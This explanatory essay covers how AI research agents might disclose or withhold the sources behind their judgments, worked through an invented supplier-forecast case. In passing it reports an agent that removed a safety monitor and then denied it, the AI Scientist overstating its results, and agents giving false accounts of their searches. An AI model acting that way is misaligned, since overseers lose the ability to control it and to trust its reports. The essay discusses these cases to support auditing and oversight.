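# When AI Research Agents Should Withhold or Reveal the Sources Behind Their Judgments

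## What a research agent relies on and who may need to see it

A research agent is an AI system that plans searches, reads sources and writes a report or a judgment from them. A judgment is a conclusion that goes beyond what any one source states, such as a probability, a risk rating or an assessment of a body of scientific research. Google launched its agent, Deep Research, in December 2024, and OpenAI offers one with the same name. OpenAI's *Deep research* (2025), an introduction for users, recommends the agent for consulting, finance and legal work. Google's *Gemini Deep Research* lists due diligence on a company among the uses of Google's agent.

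Research agents read private material as well as public. OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* lists uploaded files, document stores such as SharePoint, and industry data services that require a login as sources. Google's agent can search a user's Gmail, Drive and Chat if the user allows it. The 100 tasks in *DRBench* (2025), a test for research agents, also combine the public web with a company's chats, emails and stored documents.

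A judgment therefore often rests partly on material its reader has no right to see, and someone has to decide how much of its basis to show and to whom. Nobody can check the judgment if the agent shows too little, but showing too much may break a contract or expose a person who spoke in confidence.

### The supplier forecast

In an invented case, a manufacturer asks a research agent how likely one of its suppliers is to miss deliveries in the next six months. The agent uses eight items and answers 90%.

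| Item | Number | What stands in the way of showing it |
|---|---|---|
| Public filings by the supplier | 2 | Nothing |
| Licensed shipping database | 1 | The licence limits what the manufacturer may pass on |
| Confidential memo from another of the supplier's customers | 1 | The customer shared it in confidence |
| Interview with an employee of the supplier | 1 | The employee could suffer if the supplier learned who had talked |
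| News articles, all repeating one wire report | 3 | Nothing |

Anyone can read five of the eight items, but the 90% figure appears in none of them. The agent formed it from the whole set, so someone checking it needs to know more than whether each item exists.

### From question to report

*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI systems for scientific work, describes research agent designs as converging on one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. An agent repeats this loop many times. Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research Agent*, estimates about 80 search queries for a typical task and up to 160 for a thorough one. Each pass through the loop produces material that the agent's operator could reveal or withhold.

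In ChatGPT, an intermediate model asks the user for missing details and rewrites the request as a fuller prompt before the research model starts, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research*. The agent then proposes a plan, which the user can edit. The user can also limit the search to chosen websites, or have the agent favour those sites while it searches the rest of the web. An operator could disclose the original question, the rewritten prompt, the plan and the list of favoured sites. These determine which sources the agent finds, though they are not sources themselves. A plan to look for signs of trouble at the supplier will turn up different documents from a plan to find out how its deliveries are going.

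An agent can disclose information unintentionally while it searches. Every web query goes to an outside company, and queries that look harmless individually may be revealing together. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) built 1,001 research tasks, most of which mix a company's private documents with the public web, and gave a second AI model only the agent's web queries. In one example, the private fact is that a grocer's online traffic grew by 15% in 2020. The agent first searches the web twice for the grocer's traffic growth, then finds the figure in an internal file and puts "15%" into its next search. An observer who sees all three queries can guess the private fact.

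One small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, leaked at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of runs. Training it only to get more answers right raised the rate to 51.8%, partly because the model searched more. Training that also penalised leaks lowered the rate to 6.5% and left the model more accurate than it was before training. Gurung and colleagues call the setting a stress test because a real observer would seldom see all the queries for one task. The models they trained were also small. The order of events matters more for policy than the exact rates do. In the supplier case, a web search that combines the supplier's name with a detail from the customer memo reveals something about the memo to the search company before the agent starts writing its report. OpenAI advises developers to do the public research first and then run a second pass that can read the private data but has no web access.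 The agent then cannot use the web to follow up on anything it learns from the memo.

Next the agent reads, and its own writing starts to mix with what it found. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) formally distinguishes the external evidence returned by searching and reading from the internal working material produced by planning, analysis and synthesis. Both go into a "research state", from which the agent writes its report. In many systems, several models share the work. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, describe a searcher that compresses web pages into summaries and snippets, a researcher that turns those into notes with citations, and an orchestrator that assembles the final text. They compare the process to a game of telephone, in which both the content and the citations can degrade at each hand-off. To find where a sentence about the supplier went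 wrong, someone would need the passage, the snippet and the notes as well as the finished sentence.

During synthesis, the agent settles on its 90%. It could disclose its raw reasoning (also called its chain of thought), which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, or a reasoning summary, which is a shortened or filtered version of that text. Google's developer version leaves reasoning summaries off unless the developer turns them on. The agent then produces its report. In ChatGPT, the report comes with citations, a list of sources used and an activity history. Developers who call OpenAI's research models directly also get a list of the searches, file look-ups and code runs behind the answer.

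All this material can still leave out what a checker needs most, which is the reasoning that turned evidence into conclusions. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that agent logs record queries, retrieved papers and executed code but omit this reasoning. A complete log of the supplier run could show when the agent opened the memo but not how the memo affected the forecast.

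### Identity, content, weight and method

Disclosing a source can involve revealing at least four things, and an agent can withhold any of them while showing the others.

A source's identity is who or what it is, such as the name of the customer who wrote a memo. Its content is the information it contains, and its weight is how much it affected the agent's judgment. The agent's method is how it found, selected, weighed and combined its sources, and includes its written reasoning.

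With the memo, the agent could name the customer but withhold the text. It could quote the text without the name, although a passage about one particular order may still identify the customer who placed it. It could withhold both and still tell the reader that one confidential document accounts for a large part of the forecast. It could also publish its search terms and its rule for combining evidence without revealing any restricted source.

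People most easily overlook weight, because a list of citations seems to supply it. In *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) separate three facts that a citation tends to blur: that the agent named a source, that the source supports the claim, and that the model relied on the source when it wrote the claim. *ContextCite* (2024) calls a source corroborative if it supports a statement and contributive if it caused the model to make the statement.

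The source a model cites can differ from the one it relied on. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) reports that a small model, asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of an unrelated Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, though the Ledger article was still available. On questions based on Wikipedia, roughly one citation in seven shifted like this. The models tested had only 7 billion parameters, and the rate may well differ in the far larger ones behind commercial agents. Whatever the rate, a model can give a correct citation and still have taken its answer from somewhere else, including its training.

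So the manufacturer can see from the list of eight items what information the agent had, but not whether the 90% would have been 60% without the employee interview. To find that out, someone has to change or remove the interview and run the agent again.

### Reader, reviewer and affected person

The reader uses the agent's judgment. In the supplier case, the reader is the purchasing manager, who must decide whether to place orders elsewhere. The reviewer checks the agent's work and may be a member of the manufacturer's risk team or an outside auditor. The affected person is the person the agent judged. Here that is the supplier's owner, who may lose a contract because of the judgment and never learn that an agent was involved.

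The people who may need to see what a research agent relied on need different things from its records. Ozturk and Aydiner, who work for a company that develops an AI system with such records, say an analyst asks whether to rely on a claim, challenge it or escalate it. Auditors ask whether they can reconstruct what the system did without special access from its vendor. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, add the affected third party, who may need only to know what the agent did that concerned them, on whose authority, which organisation answers for it, and how to get it corrected. They warn that a full trace may expose sensitive data, while a compressed summary may omit the evidence needed to challenge a decision. They propose keeping one underlying record and drawing a separate view from it for each role.

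Practice seems to lag here, at least in what developers and researchers publish. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents and found that 37 clearly described monitoring or a trace of the agent's actions, but only one clearly described a way for a person to contest an action and have it reviewed. They chose the documents for their detail, and a single coder did most of the classifying, so the counts don't measure how many working systems have a way to appeal.

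Whether to disclose or withhold is therefore a separate choice for each of the four things and each audience. For the customer memo, a defensible set of choices might look like this:

| | Identity | Content | Weight | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Withheld; described as a customer of the supplier | Withheld | Shown | Short account |
| Reviewer | Shown | Shown | Shown | Full record |
| Affected person | Withheld | The substance, reworded so as not to point to the customer | Shown | Short account |

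The entry in the reader's first column is a source descriptor, a short account of a source's quality, access and possible bias that need not name the source. Other entries are debatable and would change with a different source.

The person affected by a judgment may need to know more about what a source said than the reader does, but less about who said it. It would therefore be a mistake to rank audiences from least to most trusted and give each one a little more than the last. In the employee interview, the purchasing manager might learn the employee's name and do no harm with it. The employee needs protection from the supplier's owner, yet the owner has the strongest claim to know what the employee alleged, since nobody can answer an allegation they have not heard.

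### Auditability and scalable oversight

Auditability is the degree to which someone other than the agent can trace a claim to its evidence and test whether the evidence supports it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from accountability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, which the paper defines as being able to determine whether a system complied with policy and who was responsible if it did not. Auditing is the process of determining this, and auditability is the property of the system that makes auditing possible.

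Rasheed and colleagues add a condition about effort. They call a research agent auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than the agent spent producing them (*E*<sub>verify</sub> ≪ *E*<sub>generate</sub>), using only its output, a structured record of how the claims connect to the evidence, and the cited sources. If a reviewer has to repeat the research to check it, the agent fails the test. Confidentiality matters here because the reviewer needs the cited sources. Whether work is auditable therefore depends on who is reviewing it. The supplier forecast could be auditable for a reviewer with access to the memo and the interview notes, but not for the purchasing manager.

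An agent can reveal withheld evidence later only if it stored that evidence. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows an agent called a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so giving someone access to the log later can't recover them. In their account, privacy limits how an organisation collects, keeps and redacts evidence but leaves the evidence requirements in place. Applied to a research agent, this means keeping an evidence record, a stored file that links each claim to the passages for and against it, regardless of who may later read it. The Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research*, a handbook for scientists at Harvard, similarly advises attaching evidence to each claim as soon as the agent produces it.

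This is part of the wider problem of scalable oversight. The term covers methods by which people, often helped by other AI systems, supervise AI work they could not fully check unaided. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a weaker but trusted judge, human or machine, oversees a more capable model that nobody yet has reason to trust. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says ordinary supervision fails to keep up when the agent works faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) studies a method in which AI systems argue over the answer to a task too complex for people to understand and verify directly. Such methods remain largely experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using these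 protocols in production.

Secrecy can also prevent someone from checking a judgment. The purchasing manager could read and understand a two-page memo in five minutes, but doesn't have permission to see it. A summary-only output provides a judgment and a prose summary of its basis, but no access to the sources or the evidence record, so it can prevent easy checks as well as hard ones.

Disclosure lets the manufacturer check the 90% forecast instead of taking it on trust. Without it, a mistake in how the agent read or weighed its sources can go unnoticed and affect a purchasing decision. But confidentiality can also protect the quality of the judgment, because the customer and the employee spoke expecting protection. If the agent exposes them, it may have no memo or interview to use in its next forecast. Everyone could check the filings and news that remained, but the agent would have less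 evidence to work from.

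## Testing the reasons for keeping a source or method confidential

An operator that wants to withhold a source should be able to say what harm disclosure would do and who would suffer it. How much has to stay hidden depends on whether the harm comes from naming the source or only from quoting it, and on how long the reason for withholding it lasts. The shipping database, customer memo and employee interview in the supplier case are all confidential, but they need different treatment.

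### Licensed data and trade secrets

The shipping database is the simplest case. Its vendor loses sales if customers share enough data for others to do without a subscription, and a manufacturer that quotes the data could lose its licence or face a claim for damages. Naming the database seldom causes these harms, since vendors advertise their products, though some contracts restrict that too. The purchasing manager can therefore usually learn which database the agent used and what period it covers, and perhaps a derived figure such as the share of late shipments. A reviewer who has a subscription can look up the records without reducing the vendor's sales. The restriction lasts for the term set in the contract, even if the data go stale sooner, so a manufacturer that expects audits should negotiate access for reviewers when it buys the licence.

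The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, makes a similar distinction for copyrighted text. Under the October 2025 edition, a model should refuse to reproduce a song's full lyrics but can offer to analyse its themes (OpenAI, 2025).

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A price list that the supplier sends to anyone who asks is therefore not a trade secret. Disclosure harms the owner, often permanently, because competitors can keep using what they learned. The harm usually comes from revealing the content, but revealing a title can be enough, as with a document called "Plan to close the Leeds plant". The reason for confidentiality ends when the owner publishes the information, for example in a patent, or when competitors work it out.

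An agent's method can also be a trade secret of the company that built the agent, which may justify withholding its prompts and ranking code. Trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold how much weight the agent gave the memo in one forecast, because a competitor would learn almost nothing from it. Ten thousand such weights, however, might help a competitor copy the method. Courts have procedures for examining trade secrets without publishing them, described in the section "When the person affected has a right to challenge the judgment".

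### Personal privacy and human sources

Privacy protects the people a source describes, who may not be the people who supplied it. If the employee mentioned in the interview that the supplier's production manager was on long-term sick leave, removing the employee's name would not protect the manager's privacy. The harm usually comes from quoting a source, but naming it can also cause harm. Citing a patient's file from an addiction clinic reveals that the person was a patient there, even if nothing in the file is quoted.

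Privacy can remain a reason for confidentiality throughout a person's life, and it may still apply after the information has been published. OpenAI tells its models not to give out private or sensitive information about people even if it is somewhere online. For example, a model may supply a public official's office number but not a personal one. Privacy no longer justifies confidentiality once the person consents, and it never justifies hiding information from the person it concerns.

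OpenAI also makes an exception for material the user has supplied. A model may turn an uploaded alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers, because the user already has the content and gains little from a reformatted copy. The same test works for research agents, because withholding a document from a reviewer who already has it protects nobody.

Naming a human source is dangerous because the employee could lose their job, and the manufacturer can't undo that. Quoting the employee is also dangerous if the wording or a detail points to one person. The reason for confidentiality remains after the employee leaves the supplier, since a former employer can still sue or give a bad reference. Only the employee can release the manufacturer from its promise, so the manufacturer should record exactly what it promised. If it promised only not to tell the supplier, it can still tell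 an outside reviewer, but not if it promised to tell no one.

### Hazardous content and methods people could game

Disclosing hazardous content can harm people who had no part in the decision. The harm usually comes from the details. OpenAI has its models describe methamphetamine and its dangers in general terms but leave out quantities and ratios. An agent that rates the safety of a biology laboratory could likewise name the techniques it considers risky without reproducing a protocol. But merely citing a protocol can be as harmful as quoting it, because readers can then look it up. Disclosing a method can also be hazardous. OpenAI notes that detailed rules against revealing dangerous information may themselves contain that information.

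Some security reasons for confidentiality expire on a schedule. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Nobody can issue a fix for a way to make a pathogen more infectious, so the reason to keep that method confidential may never expire.

Operators also fear that people will game a method they know. Suppose the agent counts the three news articles about the supplier as three separate pieces of evidence, although they all repeat one wire report. A supplier that knew this could issue one favorable press release, have dozens of sites reprint it and improve its rating without delivering any sooner. The manufacturer would then get worse forecasts. This harm comes mostly from disclosing the exact rule, not the names of the sources.

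Disclosing a rating method does not lead to gaming if the only way to get a better rating is to deserve one. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, publishes the approximate weight of each category in its main score, including 35% for payment history, but keeps the formula secret. A borrower who responds by paying bills on time is doing what lenders want. The fear of gaming also gives little reason to hide the method from a reviewer, who has no rating to improve. This reason for secrecy ends when the operator changes the method or people work it out from the results. If a single press release can shift a forecast, the operator should fix the method whether or not anyone knows about the weakness.

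### Evidence that exists only because someone promised secrecy

The best argument for confidentiality is that it makes judgments more accurate. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have reported mistakes and near misses, often their own, to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't use the reports to punish the people who wrote them. Without that protection, many people would probably not report errors that caused no accident, and nobody could learn from them.

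The customer memo is similar. If the manufacturer exposed this customer, other customers would hear of it. Some would stop sharing information, and others would keep talking but say less, which is harder to notice.

This argument supports hiding who spoke more than hiding what they said. NASA, for example, publishes the substance of its reports. Secrecy also protects sources who are mistaken or have something to gain. The customer that wrote the memo competes with the manufacturer for the supplier's capacity, and would get its orders sooner if the manufacturer went elsewhere. To allow for that motive, the purchasing manager needs to know at least that the memo came from another customer. A reviewer who knows the customer's name could check whether it is short of parts.

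Operators should also ask the source before assuming it would object. A customer who would never let the supplier see the memo might let one outside reviewer read it under a confidentiality agreement.

### Reasons that fail

Thin sourcing is a common but bad reason for secrecy. If the 90% rests on one memo, one interview and a wire report counted three times, the manufacturer's research team may prefer to describe its basis as "a range of confidential and public sources". Disclosing the sources would embarrass the team, but it would help the purchasing manager, who would then trust the number less. A simple test is whether the team would still want secrecy if the evidence were strong.

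Other reasons fail because they are used to withhold more than they justify. The memo's confidentiality doesn't justify withholding the two public filings. The employee's need for protection from the supplier doesn't justify keeping the interview from an auditor, unless the promise of confidentiality also covered auditors or the auditor has ties to the supplier.

Sources can also be kept secret without anyone choosing it. OpenAI tells its models to treat unlabelled content as confidential. That is a sensible precaution for a model that can't ask the owner, but an agent may then withhold a harmless document because an employee uploaded it without a label. The manufacturer can avoid this by recording, when it adds each source, the reason for any restriction, the audiences it covers and a review date.

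### How summaries, searches and refusals give a source away

A summary can reveal a source without naming it. For example, an agent might write that "an aerospace customer reported that brackets ordered in March arrived eleven weeks late". The supplier has 40 customers, six of them in aerospace, and only one of those six ordered brackets in March. The purchasing manager can't tell which customer it was, but the supplier's owner can. An operator should therefore check whether the best-informed person who might see the summary, often the person it affects, could identify the source. Comparing two versions of a forecast can also reveal a source. If the forecast jumps from 60% to 90% the day after an employee visits the manufacturer, the owner may guess who talked. OpenAI's 2025 rules forbid models to disclose confidential material even in paraphrase if someone could reconstruct the original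 from it.

Clues can also add up across an agent's web searches, which Gurung and colleagues call the mosaic effect. For their headline figure, they count a run as leaking if an observer who sees only the searches can either answer a prepared question about the private documents or state a private fact without being given a question. Using prepared questions slightly overstates the danger because they point the observer towards the secret.

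Warning a model in the prompt to be careful did not reliably prevent leaks. For the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the warning cut the share of runs that leaked from 34.0% to 25.5%, apparently because the model searched the web less. Of the six models tested, the warning helped one a great deal and another hardly at all.

Training against leaks lowered the leakage rate to 6.5% and changed how the model worded its searches. The trained model searched the web more often than the original, 5.1 times per task compared with 3.8, but only 16.8% of its searches named the company, down from 42.9%. The share containing a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%. A filter that removed every name from the searches lowered leakage further, to 1.1%, but the share of tasks the model solved dropped from 58.1% to 52.6%.

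The measured rate also depends on which model plays the observer. When Gurung and colleagues used Anthropic's Opus 4.7, it found leaks in 14.3% of the trained model's runs on 100 test tasks, against 7.3% for the original observer. Opus also scored the guesses, so part of the gap may come from more lenient scoring. Still, an operator should assume that a better model could infer more from the same search log. The private facts came from only three invented companies, and the study did not test how often a finished summary reveals its sources. An operator would have to test that itself, for instance by giving summaries to someone who knows the industry and asking them to name the source.

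A refusal can reveal the source if the agent refuses only when a guess is right. If the supplier's owner asks whether the memo came from Company A, then Company B, then Company C, and the agent answers "no" twice before declining to comment, the owner can infer that it came from Company C. The agent can prevent this by giving the same refusal for every name, including the wrong ones.

### Declining to reveal and lying

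An agent can protect the customer memo in several ways, some more honest than others. It can say that it relied on a confidential document it can't name. It can leave the memo out and let the reader assume its source list is complete. Or it can state that it used only public sources.

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec ranks such options from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and revealing confidential information. It permits an outright lie only as a last resort, mainly to protect something that instructions explicitly mark as confidential, and never to protect something the model merely assumes is confidential. OpenAI allows such lies because a determined questioner learns a little from every refusal, as in the guessing game just described. It expects these cases to be extremely rare in normal use.

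OpenAI defines a lie of omission as deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. By that definition, a report that lists the filings and the news but omits the memo is a lie of omission, because the purchasing manager would read the 90% quite differently if they knew about the memo. OpenAI also tells models not to confirm or deny the content of confidential material when a user probes for it. An operator that wants its agent to admit that a hidden source exists should therefore authorise this explicitly.

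OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026, and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of these values, honesty and transparency, as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), compares the new edition with the old and finds them "philosophically and practically similar". The order of priority among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users is essentially the same, though the highest-level rules now put more emphasis on not exposing private personal information. Mowshowitz's review concentrates on what looked new and important, and gives the rule on lying its own heading. Any policy based on the 2025 ranking is worth checking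 against the current text.

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude may decline to share its instructions or to say which model a product runs on, but it should not deny being Claude. It should basically never lie or actively deceive anyone, which includes creating a false impression with true statements. OpenAI's 2025 edition was more permissive. In one of its examples, a company tells its chatbot to hide that it runs on GPT-4, and OpenAI accepts "I'm not sure" as an answer.

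The stricter standard is better for a research agent. If readers know that the agent may lie about its sources to protect one of them, they can't rely on anything it says about the others. Uniform refusals also remove most of the need to lie.

Published rules are aims, however, and models don't always follow them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training can lag behind the rules or teach behaviour that conflicts with them. It also describes truthfulness as a default that users and developers can override only with explicit instructions. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week before the October update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. An operator should therefore keep its own record of which sources the agent opened and check the agent's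 account against it.

### When disclosure is worth its cost

Suppose a reason for secrecy passes these tests. The manufacturer must still decide whether the harm it would prevent outweighs the value of a better check. A simple rule is to disclose to an audience when

*e* × *L* × (*d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>0</sub>) > *H* + *C*

Here *e* is the chance that the judgment is wrong and *L* is the loss if it is wrong. The chance that someone catches the error is *d*<sub>1</sub> with the sources and *d*<sub>0</sub> without them. *H* is the expected harm of disclosure, which is the chance of a leak multiplied by the harm it would cause, and *C* is the cost of the review.

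To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the supplier forecast has a 10% chance of being wrong, and acting on a wrong forecast would cost $2,000,000. The forecast is wrong if the evidence doesn't support a figure near 90%. On-time delivery alone doesn't make it wrong, so this 10% is not the remainder of the 90% forecast. A checker would catch an error 60% of the time with the memo and interview and 20% without them, so the benefit of disclosure is 0.10 × $2,000,000 × (0.60 − 0.20), or $80,000.

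A leak would cost the manufacturer $3,000,000 in legal claims and lost sources. The manufacturer could show the material to everyone who reads the forecast, or only to one reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

| | All readers | One bound reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Chance of a leak | 5% | 0.2% |
| Expected harm | $150,000 | $6,000 |
| Cost of review | None | $5,000 |
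| Net result | −$70,000 | +$69,000 |

So the manufacturer should show the sources to the reviewer but not to all readers. This conclusion doesn't depend on precise estimates. Even if the reviewer were ten times as likely to leak, the total cost would be $65,000, still less than the benefit. Showing the sources to all readers would be worth the cost only if the forecast had more than about a 19% chance of being wrong.

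Once the reviewer has checked the forecast, other readers help only by catching errors the reviewer missed, so the benefits of showing the sources to each audience can't simply be added together. If other readers raised the chance of detecting an error from 60% to 65%, showing them the sources would be worth another $10,000, far less than the $150,000 expected harm.

The manufacturer can also apply the rule to disclosing part of a source. Telling readers only that a large share of the forecast rests on one customer's memo might raise their chance of catching an error from 20% to 30%, which is worth $20,000 if there is no reviewer. If this disclosure had a 0.1% chance of exposing the customer, the expected harm would be $3,000.

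The rule depends on estimates, and people who favour secrecy can always raise their estimate of the loss from a leak. Someone other than the team that produced the forecast should therefore review the estimates. The manufacturer can measure the detection rates directly by planting known errors in old forecasts and counting how many reviewers find with and without the sources. It should also count false alarms, since wrongly rejecting a sound forecast causes a loss that the formula leaves out. On the other hand, a team that expects a review may take more care and make fewer errors.

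More seriously, the sum doesn't account for who bears the losses. The $3,000,000 is the manufacturer's own loss, but the employee who gave the interview could lose a livelihood, and the supplier's owner could lose a contract over a false allegation. Including those losses would make the sum more complete, but the manufacturer could still trade other people's losses against its own gains.

Rights and promises therefore have to set limits before the calculation starts. A gain of $69,000 doesn't release the manufacturer from a promise to keep the employee's name secret. The supplier's owner may have a right to hear the allegation even if telling them would fail the rule.

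## Recording and checking the evidence for each claim

The manufacturer should keep an evidence record for the supplier forecast even if no one ever reads it. Suppose the supplier delivers on time for six months and the purchasing manager wants to know where the 90% came from. Without a record, the research team could only run the agent again. Rasheed and colleagues point out that a second run may not recover the reasoning of the first, because the model can make different, unlogged choices. The sources may also have changed, since web pages disappear, database vendors revise their figures, and the employee may no longer want to talk.

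A record also lets the manufacturer trace the effects of a bad source. If the customer who wrote the memo later admits confusing two suppliers, the research team can look up every claim that rested on the memo, in this forecast and any other. A list of sources at the end of each report would show which reports used the memo, but not which claims to withdraw.

The obvious objection to keeping this record is that it can leak. Before the agent ran, the employee's name was in one interviewer's notes and the memo was in one inbox. The record puts both in one place, with an explanation of how each bears on the supplier, and the supplier's owner would want to read it. Hackers could steal it, and a court could order the manufacturer to hand it over in a lawsuit.

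The manufacturer can reduce this risk by recording less and storing it in separate places. The entry for a claim needs the supporting passage but not the whole memo. It can refer to the employee by a code, and the manufacturer can keep the key to the codes in another system that fewer people can open. Refusing to keep a record removes less risk than it seems to, because the agent's ordinary logs often contain the same passages. In the invented figures of the previous section, a leak costs $3,000,000, so a record that added 0.1% to the chance of a leak would add an expected cost of $3,000. The reviewer's check was worth $80,000, and it would be slower and less reliable without the record.

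Some promises rule out a full record. If the interviewer promised to destroy the notes after use, the record can state only that an interview took place, who conducted it and which claims depend on it. A reviewer should then treat those claims as unchecked.

### What an action log leaves out

Most research agents already log their searches, page visits and code runs. Rasheed and colleagues use the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that writes machine-learning papers, to show why these logs are not enough. In one project, the AI Scientist tried to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Its method raised accuracy but used 23% more computation and took 18% longer. The paper still claimed that the method made training more efficient. The logs contained the code and results but did not record why the system treated higher accuracy as efficiency.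 Outside evaluators spent hours reconstructing what had happened from the code and logs.

Two runs can also leave identical logs even though the agent acted for different reasons. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe an agent that diagnoses database failures. Its log entry for checking a component is the same whether it was working through every layer of the system in order or went there because of the error message. In the supplier case, a reviewer would want to know whether the agent opened the shipping database to look for evidence against the memo or only to find a figure that agrees with it, but the log would be the same either way.

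In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a standard for recording where data came from. PROV describes a document's history using entities, such as the memo and the finished report, activities, such as searching and summarising, and agents, the people or programs responsible for the activities. It also records how these are related, for instance that an activity used one entity and generated another. Someone with a PROV record of the supplier forecast could trace the finished report back to the memo, the filings and the database.

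A path from a report to a source looks the same whether the source supported a claim, contradicted it, or was only in the agent's working notes while it wrote. The path alone therefore can't show that the source supports the report. For this reason, Rasheed and colleagues treat PROV as a foundation that still lacks the links reviewers need most, which are those between each claim and its evidence.

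### An entry in the evidence record

In their design, each source in the record has an address, an excerpt and a retrieval time. Each reasoning step has a label (deduction, induction or synthesis) and the name of the model that performed it. Each claim has its wording and its place in the report. Links between these items record whether one supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another. Each supporting link also has a strength between 0 and 1.

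An entry for one claim in the supplier report might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "At least one other customer has had a serious delay this year" |
| Place in the report | Page 2, third paragraph |
| Evidence for | Confidential memo, paragraph 3: brackets ordered in March arrived eleven weeks late |
| Evidence against | Public filing, page 14: deliveries were "broadly on schedule" |
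| Treatment of the conflict | Claim retained, because the filing gives an average over all customers (agent's own account) |
| Result of the check | Supported; the reviewer read both passages |
| Restriction | Promise to the customer; covers readers and the supplier, but not the bound reviewer; review in 12 months |
| Description for readers | A customer of the supplier |
| Stored copy | The one paragraph, in the restricted store |

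The claim omits details that could identify the customer, but the record includes them so the reviewer can judge whether "serious" is fair. Vague claims are easier to support than precise ones, so a report written to protect its sources may do well on citation checks partly because its claims are vaguer.

The agent will usually write these entries itself, and its account may be wrong. Vispute and Kadam, who work on Oracle's cloud service, warn that an agent can supply a tidy reason after the fact or fill the fields with plausible but empty phrases. They suggest placing software between the agent and its tools to log every request in a file the agent can't alter. A second program then compares this log with the agent's account and scores how well they match from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, an agent reported searching the Montreal data centre region, but its request named Ashburn.

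This comparison can expose a false account of what the agent did, but not of why. Vispute and Kadam have tried their record format only in a preliminary deployment, but an operator can already apply the principle by marking which fields come from the agent and which from an independent log.

### Four measures of auditability

Rasheed and colleagues propose a set of measures called the Auditable Autonomous Research standard. The last column applies them to invented figures for the supplier report.

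| Measure | Definition | Supplier report |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to a source, divided by all claims | 16 of 20 claims, or 0.80 |
| Provenance soundness | Pairs of claim and cited source in which the source supports the claim, divided by all such pairs | 18 of 25 pairs, or 0.72 |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the agent reports, divided by all conflicts between its sources | 1 of 4 conflicts, or 0.25 |
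| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to verify a claim, given the claim, its path and its sources | 30 minutes for 5 claims, or 6 minutes each |

For soundness, a checker gives each pair a score *v*(*c*, *s*) between 0 and 1 for how strongly source *s* supports claim *c*. The pair counts as sound if the score exceeds a threshold chosen for the field. With *P* as the set of all pairs, soundness is

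(1 / |*P*|) × the number of pairs in *P* for which *v*(*c*, *s*) > threshold

An agent can have high coverage but low soundness if it links its claims to sources that don't support them. A reviewer who checks only that every sentence has a citation learns about coverage but not soundness.

Contradiction transparency is the hardest to measure, because someone has to find the conflicts the agent left out. A careless search makes the agent look better. If the reviewer in the supplier case had found only two of the four conflicts, the score would have been 0.50. Audit effort depends on who is checking. The estimate of six minutes per claim is for reviewers with access to the memo. Others could not complete the check, however long they spent.

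Soundness is also a better measure for some claims than for others. The shipping database can support a statement about late shipments, but no single source can support the 90% forecast. A high score would show that the facts behind the forecast are sound, but it would not test the forecast.

Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the measures with a worked example but have not tried them on working agents. They expect the objection that such records cost too much and slow the agent down. They answer that automated checks on a finished record take milliseconds per claim, while an unreliable report takes up hours of expert time later. That is plausible for checks a program can do alone, but a person who has to read the memo still needs the six minutes.

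### Checking a citation step by step

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, automated a check that a human reviewer could also follow.

1. **Extract the pairs.** A program splits the agent's report into sentences and matches each with its citations. A citation at the end of a passage counts for all the uncited sentences before it. This follows the way models usually cite, but it can blame a source for a sentence it was never meant to support.
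2. **Fetch the source.** Onweller and colleagues download each page again. Hirsch and colleagues instead take the documents from the agent's own log, which avoids paywalls and pages that have changed since the agent read them. For the memo and the interview, a stored copy may be the only one the reviewer can get.
3. **Test that it opens.** A link fails if it leads to an error, a timeout or a blocked page.
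4. **Test that it is relevant.** The source must address the same topic as the claim.
5. **Test that it supports the claim.** The checker compares the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with those in the source.

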